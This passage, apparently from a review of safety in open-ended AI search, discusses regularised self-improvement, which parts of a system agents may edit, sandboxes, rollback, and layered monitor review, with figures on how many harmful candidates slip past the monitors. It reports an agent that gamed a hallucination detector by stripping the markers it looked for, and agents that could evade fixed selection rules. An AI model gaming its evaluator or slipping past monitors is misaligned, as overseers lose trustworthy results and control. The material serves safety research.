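The rule controls only the effect of selection, so length can still grow if the variation step tends to add code, as a language model's edits may well do. A penalty that is too large removes code that would have become useful later and can leave a population of tiny programs that do nothing.

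A hard cap is simpler, and its guarantee doesn't depend on statistics. A maximum program length would have stopped the runaway growth in Tierra. Limits on computation work the same way, but they restrict only the computation included in the total. The cap that Ahmed and colleagues set for Organon's agent includes failed attempts at producing candidates, but not the computation the agent uses to analyse its search. They didn't test what the cap prevents.

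### Regularising self-improvement

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), short for regularised recursive self-improvement, is the most direct test of limits on growth in self-modifying agents. In machine learning, regularisation usually means constraining a model so that it does not fit its training data too closely. *RRSI* applies this idea to the scaffold around a frozen language model. The agent may still edit any part of the scaffold, but rules restrict how it proposes edits and which ones it keeps.

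RRSI limits how many separate edits a proposal can combine, and lowers that limit during the run. *BioMed Harness* (2026), which uses RRSI in a system for analysing patient data, allows up to three edits per proposal at the start, two halfway through its 20 rounds, and one at the end. Large early proposals can introduce changes that only work together, while small later ones make it clearer which edit helped. RRSI also records every evaluated proposal so that the agent doesn't keep retrying failed ideas. If progress stalls, RRSI reserves some edits for parts of the scaffold that the agent has not yet changed.

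Selection has four further rules:

- Before testing, a language model rejects edits that contain answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
- A candidate's score may not fall below the best score so far by more than the measured noise. If the best score is 80 and the noise is 1 point, a candidate with 79.5 can pass, but a successor with 78.8 can't, although it is only 0.7 points worse than its parent. This prevents a slow decline through losses too small to notice.
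- A candidate that uses more computation must earn it. Its relative increase in cost may not exceed β₀ + β₁ × (gain in score). If β₀ were 5 per cent and β₁ were 10 per cent per point, a gain of 2 points would justify up to 25 per cent more computation.
- Parts of the scaffold that repeatedly fail to produce gains become targets for removal.

Xia's team evolved scaffolds on legal tasks, then tested them on three other benchmarks of office and professional work. They also removed parts of the method to see which rules mattered.

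| Version | Score on the tasks used for evolution | Average on three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Evolution without the rules | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Selection rules only | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Proposal rules only | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Without the rules, evolution raised the score used for selection by 3.4 points but the average on other benchmarks by only 0.6. With them, RRSI raised the selection score by 1.1 points and the average on other benchmarks by 3.9. An operator who compared the two scaffolds by selection score would have picked the one that improved less on other benchmarks. This is good evidence that limiting a search can improve what it produces, since the rules did not lower scores on the new benchmarks. The gains also appeared on engineering tasks graded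 by simulation, so they don't depend on scoring well with a language-model judge.

Some of the other results are less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold evolved on different coding tasks improved from 82.0 to 83.8 per cent, which is about the typical chance variation in a score on the benchmark's 500 tasks. RRSI slowed the growth in computation but did not stop it, and the final scaffold used 55 per cent more tokens than the original. Unlike an error budget, RRSI offers no formal guarantee. Xia and colleagues measured how well the agents did their work but not whether they still refused harmful requests, so the results do not show that regularisation prevents the loss of safeguards.

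*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a related method, SkillEvoReg, for agents that revise written instructions. It hides random parts of the instructions while the agent attempts a task, then bases the revision on that attempt. This is meant to keep the agent from relying on a particular combination of instructions.

### Limiting where the search goes

All the limits above let a search move in any direction. Some researchers have proposed closing off dangerous regions instead, but they offer this as future work and report no results from an open-ended search.

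Sheth and colleagues suggest testing only candidates within a distance ε of behaviour already known to be safe, as researchers do in safe exploration for robots. This works if risk changes gradually. For example, if a known behaviour is 2 units below the acceptable risk limit, and risk rises by at most 4 units per unit of distance, then every behaviour within 2/4 = 0.5 units of it is safe. Risk doesn't change gradually in computer code, because changing a single character can turn a command that deletes one file into one that deletes them all. For behaviour that is hard to measure, Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate both novelty and risk, but these estimates would be another proxy for the search to exploit.

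If the constraint keeps the safe region fixed, an open-ended search eventually runs out of new things to find in it. If each behaviour that passes testing instead becomes the centre of a new safe region, the search can travel any distance in small steps, but its safety then depends on every test along the way being right.

They also propose making safety part of the minimal criterion in minimal criterion coevolution. A maze-solving robot could then reproduce only if it solved a maze without hitting a wall. Exceeding the criterion brings no reward, so there is less pressure to inflate a safety score than if safety earned points. But candidates can still gain by cheating to pass, as Avida's programs did in Ofria's test of copying speed.

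Sheth and colleagues also propose complexity and novelty budgets, which would limit how much, or how quickly, each new product may differ from the last, to keep the results simple enough for people to check. They don't specify a measure or a limit. A budget would have to cover both the size and the rate of change. If each version may change 50 lines of code but the system produces a version every hour, a reviewer has 1,200 changed lines to read each day. RRSI's limit on edits is the closest thing to a tested example, but it was meant to improve performance on new tasks, and the experiments did not measure whether it made the changes easier for people to follow.

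Sheth and colleagues expect any such budget to reduce speed or novelty, because they think a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety together. They argue for this trade-off from the nature of open-ended search and don't measure it.

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, but did not run, two benchmarks for one part of controlling an open-ended search: whether it can avoid forbidden results while it explores. In the first, MAP-Elites would evolve images, with one cell for each kind of object that a classifier can name. The search would have to find high-scoring images for every cell on a wanted list without ever producing one for a cell on a forbidden list, and it could only choose which cells to breed from. In the second, a simpler version for novelty search, a robot would have to discover as many new behaviours as possible without the search ever testing one that crashes into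 a wall.

The word "ever" makes these tests hard. A search that ran for 250,000 evaluations, like those in the original maze experiments, would need a risk below about one in five million per evaluation to have a 95 per cent chance of a clean run. It would also have to predict which candidates are dangerous before testing them. Avoiding parents close to a forbidden cell might help, because most parents in Mouret and Clune's grid were in cells near their offspring's. But lineages there often crossed many regions, so closing one could also block the route to something the designers want.

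## Fixed components, containment and human control

An agent that can edit its own search might remove limits on selection pressure or program length. Designers therefore prevent the agents from changing some parts of the system, run the agents where they can do little damage, and leave some decisions to people.

### What the agents can edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both let agents rewrite their own code, but they draw the boundary in different places.

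| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | editable | editable |
| Procedure for making improvements | partly editable | editable |
| Parent selection | fixed | fixed, except in one trial |
| Tasks and evaluator | fixed | fixed |
| Model weights | fixed | fixed |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can improve the tools they use to make changes, but not the hand-written step that tells them what to change. Hyperagents can rewrite both. The table's entry for the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluator is less certain than the others. Zhang and colleagues describe an algorithm in which agents edit only their own code, but their ethics statement restricts self-improvement to that code "and evaluation harnesses", which may mean that agents could also edit the programs that ran the tests.

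In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator and parent selection fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. This may limit improvement, which levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the evaluation never changed. The researchers would like future versions to edit more of the system, eventually including the hardware. Each such step would leave operators with fewer components they can rely on to stay the same.

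A fixed part can lose its effect even if no agent edits it. In the hallucination experiment, the detector never changed, but one agent removed the markers that the detector looked for. An agent can also do a fixed step's work within a step that it can edit. Hyperagents decide how much computation to use in each iteration, up to a time limit, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a hyperagent could run a small evolutionary search during a single self-modification. It might make 20 variants, test them by its own standard and submit only the one that scores highest. The fixed rule for choosing parents would then apply only to that variant.

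### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary trial, the *Hyperagents* team let agents rewrite parent selection. Each run started with random selection, and in every iteration the newest agent picked the next parents using whatever rule its code then contained. Within the first few iterations of all five runs, the agents introduced versions of a standard rule for balancing promising options against untried ones:

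value = score + c × √(log(N + 1)/(n + 1)).

Here N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number the agent has, and c sets how strongly the rule favours agents that have rarely been parents. If N is 20 and c is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.8 and has nine children gets a value of 1.08. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no children gets 1.37, so it becomes the parent. If c is 0.1 instead, the values are 0.86 and 0.67, and the higher-scoring agent becomes the parent. In several runs, the agents also wrote code to increase c when scores in the archive barely varied.

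On test tasks in paper review and robot rewards, the initial agent's average score was 0.030. The average rose to 0.428 with random parent selection, 0.491 with the agents' own selection rules and 0.532 with the usual hand-written rule. None of the differences between the three rules was statistically significant, so the trial provides no evidence that fixing parent selection held the search back. It also doesn't show whether agents could improve on the hand-written rule, because they started from random selection.

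The trial measured performance but not how easy the system was to control. The newest agent chose the parents even if it had scored badly, so a faulty rule could misdirect the search until a later agent replaced it. Organon's agent made a mistake of this kind when it kept its five weakest candidates. A rule that favoured an agent's own descendants would be worse. It would tend to persist, because the next agent to choose parents would usually be a descendant that had inherited it.

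Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-modifying system one unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. They have not tested this. Such a part would stay in place as the agents changed, but it would have to detect faults in agents much more complicated than those its designers knew.

### Sandboxes, lineage records and rollback

A sandbox is an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The hyperagents ran in sandboxes with a restricted workspace and limits on time, memory and computation. They had no general internet access, but could install common software packages from a mirror, a separate copy of the public collections. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had limited network access and could not alter the computer that hosted them. Neither system was completely sealed, because the agents had to exchange messages with language models running on the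 model providers' computers.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | damage to the host computer | exploits of the evaluator |
| Restricted network | copying code out or looking up answers | results that people take out themselves |
| Time and resource limits | endless loops, exhausted memory | slow growth over many iterations |
| Lineage records | changes that nobody can trace | changes that nobody reads |
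| Rollback | bad edits that would otherwise stay in the code | effects outside the system |

None of these safeguards makes a result correct. The agent in the hallucination experiment did not need to escape the sandbox to get its perfect score. If the team had trusted that score and released the agent as a cure for hallucination, the sandbox would not have protected the people who used it. The team did not use any of its evolved agents for real software development, which protected others from flaws that the tests had missed. It planned to publish the code with sandboxing on by default, but users can switch that off.

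A lineage record helps operators find where a fault began. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive stores every change with its test results. If a fault appears in a lineage of 32 edits and persists, an operator can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the cause, and repeat, finding the edit after five tests. To roll back, the operator then returns to the version before that edit and removes the versions descended from the edit.

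Removing a bad idea is harder with hyperagents, because each one can read the evaluation results of earlier agents throughout the archive. One hyperagent, for example, left notes about combining the strengths of generations 55 and 64. A bad idea can reach agents that don't descend from its source, so removing the source's descendants would not remove the idea. The team logged every prompt and tool call, so an operator could trace what each agent had read, but this would take much more work.

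A record of a search also doesn't show what would have happened under different conditions. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that small differences early in an open-ended search can lead to very different results. Changing one thing and rerunning the search may therefore not reveal what that change did. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring this sensitivity by stopping a search at a fixed point and continuing it as several copies with different random choices. If the copies produce similar results, operators have some basis for predicting the next run.

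### People choosing the parents

In interactive evolution, people choose which candidates reproduce. The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors a set of images, each drawn by a small neural network. Visitors picked the images they liked, and the program bred the next set from them. Visitors could also publish an image, and anyone else could continue evolving it. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 evolved images and more than 1,000 users over seven years.

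In Picbreeder, a picture reproduces only if a person chooses it, and there is no automatic score to exploit. But people can select only on what they notice. This works for pictures, where only appearance matters. If people bred computer programs the same way, they would favour programs that looked right, including any whose faults were hard to see.

Woolley and Stanley (2014) combined interactive evolution with novelty search in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*. The user picks out interesting behaviours and can then have novelty search fill the next generation with descendants that behave in new ways. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2012) argue that a person may recognise a promising step that selection based on distance from the goal would discard.

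According to Ecoffet and colleagues, these experiments showed that human input can make a search more efficient, but they leave it to future studies to determine whether it also makes the products safer. They warn that relying on people can be too expensive, and suggest training a model on people's choices to do most of the selecting. The search would then be optimising against a model of human preferences, which is another proxy.

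### Reviewing thousands of candidates a day

Picbreeder produced about four evolved images a day. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench produced 80 agents in two weeks, or fewer than six a day, so one person could have read every change. Other searches produce far too much for one person to review. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to discover a useful rule for packing items into bins, which would take a person about eight working years to review at one minute per iteration.

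Sheth and colleagues propose reviewing in layers, where monitors that use little compute check every candidate and pass suspicious ones to more capable reviewers. Suppose a search produces 5,000 candidates a day, ten of them harmful, and each layer catches 90 per cent of the harmful candidates it examines. The monitor passes 200 candidates to a stronger model, which passes 20 to a person.

| Reviewer | Candidates examined | Harmful ones among them | Harmful ones caught |
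|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 5,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Stronger model | 200 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Person | 20 | 8.1 | 7.3 |

If each candidate takes ten minutes to check, layering cuts the person's work from 833 hours a day to just over three. But nearly three harmful candidates get through each day, compared with one if a person with the same accuracy checked everything. More get through because layering stops a harmful candidate only if every stage catches it.

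Spot checks would rarely find the harmful candidates that the monitors miss. If the person also read 20 random candidates a day from those the monitors had cleared, the daily chance of finding a harmful one would be below 1 per cent. Running two different monitors at the start and passing on anything that either one flags would help more. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 1 per cent of the harmful candidates instead of 10 per cent. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same candidates, so the gain would be smaller.

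Reviewers can also save time by checking only the candidates that are about to become parents. If each parent has 50 offspring, 5,000 candidates a day require 100 approvals, or about 17 hours of reading. An unapproved candidate can't pass an exploit to offspring. Vesper already works roughly like this, with a language model as the reviewer. Human approval would be slower, and the search would have to wait for it. Candidates also run their tests before they are reviewed, so the sandbox still has to contain any harm they do during testing.

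A person who must approve reproduction has little control if they can't understand what they are approving. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code increasingly hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues suggest favouring systems designed to explain themselves to people, and say that a well-directed system should also alert its users to unexpected and possibly important results. That would help a reviewer make better use of their three hours, but they would depend on the system to judge what was important.

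### Whether control costs creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other. The second society would probably make much less progress, while the first might also discover and publish better ways to make weapons. They argue that it is unclear how to design a system of innovation that keeps most of the benefit with little of the risk.

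They also doubt that designers can predict what their constraints will do. The designer of an open-ended search is like someone regulating an economy, who sets the rules but not the products. The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. One difference is that people chose which foxes bred, while the toads bred on their own. This favours keeping control of reproduction, though three cases are too few to establish this.

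Different controls on open-ended search restrict different things. Closing off a region of the search also rules out anything useful there. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026) warns that overly tight constraints of this sort may limit the creativity that makes open-ended AI valuable. A sandbox lets the search try anything that doesn't need outside resources. Refusing to deploy a result means giving up its use, but the search can still discover it. People can therefore accept a strict sandbox and strict deployment rules while disagreeing about how freely the search should explore.

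Hughes and colleagues think that control and creativity partly depend on each other. An undirected search through all of mathematics might mostly produce obscure theorems, so being able to steer it would make it both safer and more useful. Their definition of open-endedness also requires that people can still learn from a system's results. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to steer such a search effectively while keeping it open-ended. Developers may also find it easy to steer a search towards useful results that have harmful side effects, so usefulness alone won't give them enough reason to make it safe.

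They also argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. An AI that surpassed everyone at a wide range of tasks would have to create new knowledge, which they think a model trained only on a fixed dataset is unlikely to do. If they are right, avoiding open-ended systems would mean giving up superhuman AI. They also expect people to need open-ended discovery to manage its risks, much as societies develop new laws and institutions. They hope safety measures can get stronger in response to each failure, but this works only for failures that people survive and can repair.

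Sheth and colleagues discuss a more sceptical view, that open-ended systems are too hard to constrain, so safety measures will either fail or destroy the benefits. They reply that finding risks early can preserve the benefits and avoid hasty regulation later. Their reply answers the worry about lost benefits better than it answers the claim that control is futile. If control were futile, that would be a reason to avoid running powerful open-ended searches rather than to run them without safeguards.

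Others think open-ended search can improve safety, as when Rainbow Teaming uses it to find a model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but note that the same ability to adapt can produce failures nobody has tested for. They are less persuaded that groups of agents will learn to cooperate and so regulate themselves, because cooperation seen in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or less restricted one.

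### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues make the strongest claim about the trade-offs of control. They describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed (how quickly the system produces new things) and novelty (how original those things are). They say that a system can't maximise all three at once, and that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". The second claim is much stronger than the first. In a carelessly designed system, fixing a bug that crashes good candidates and also exposes the answers to the system's tests could improve all three.

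Neither statement comes with a proof. The main evidence is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days while its registry of add-on skills grew to over 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. The audit shows that a fast-growing system had many flaws, but there is no slower-growing system to compare it with. A registry a tenth of the size would have about a tenth as many vulnerabilities if its developers were equally careless.

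The trade-off does follow if people have to check every candidate and more original ones take longer to check. Let s be the number of candidates per day, r the hours needed to review each one, and H the hours of review available. People can check everything only if

s × r ≤ H.

Five reviewers working eight hours a day can check 240 candidates daily if each candidate takes ten minutes, but only 80 if greater novelty raises this to 30 minutes. The operators then have to slow the search, restrict its novelty, hire more reviewers or let some candidates through unchecked.

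An exact checker can remove this constraint. A proof checker needs no extra time when the idea behind a proof is surprising. If it takes one second per proof, a single computer can check 86,400 a day. Speed and novelty can then both increase without errors getting through, provided that people have stated the right requirement. Correct results can still be harmful. A valid proof that an encryption method is easy to break would pass the checker and could endanger everyone who relied on that method.

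The triangle is therefore most plausible where checking needs human judgement and harm is hard to define, as with agents that act on the internet. Sheth and colleagues recommend choosing the balance for each application, with more freedom for art and games than for medicine or robots. But the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable in every field goes beyond their evidence.

### Pacing AI that builds AI

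The same difficulties arise in the wider loop in which AI models help build their successors. Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, and companies to assess large-scale risks with outside organisations. Audits take time, so a law might also make developers wait, say 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next one. People could use that time to test the new model, but agents could still rewrite the code around existing models. In 90 days, they could complete six runs like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. A law might instead limit how capable a model may become until its developers show that their safeguards are adequate. That limit would need a measure of ability, which would be another proxy, and developers could make models more capable in ways the measure doesn't capture.
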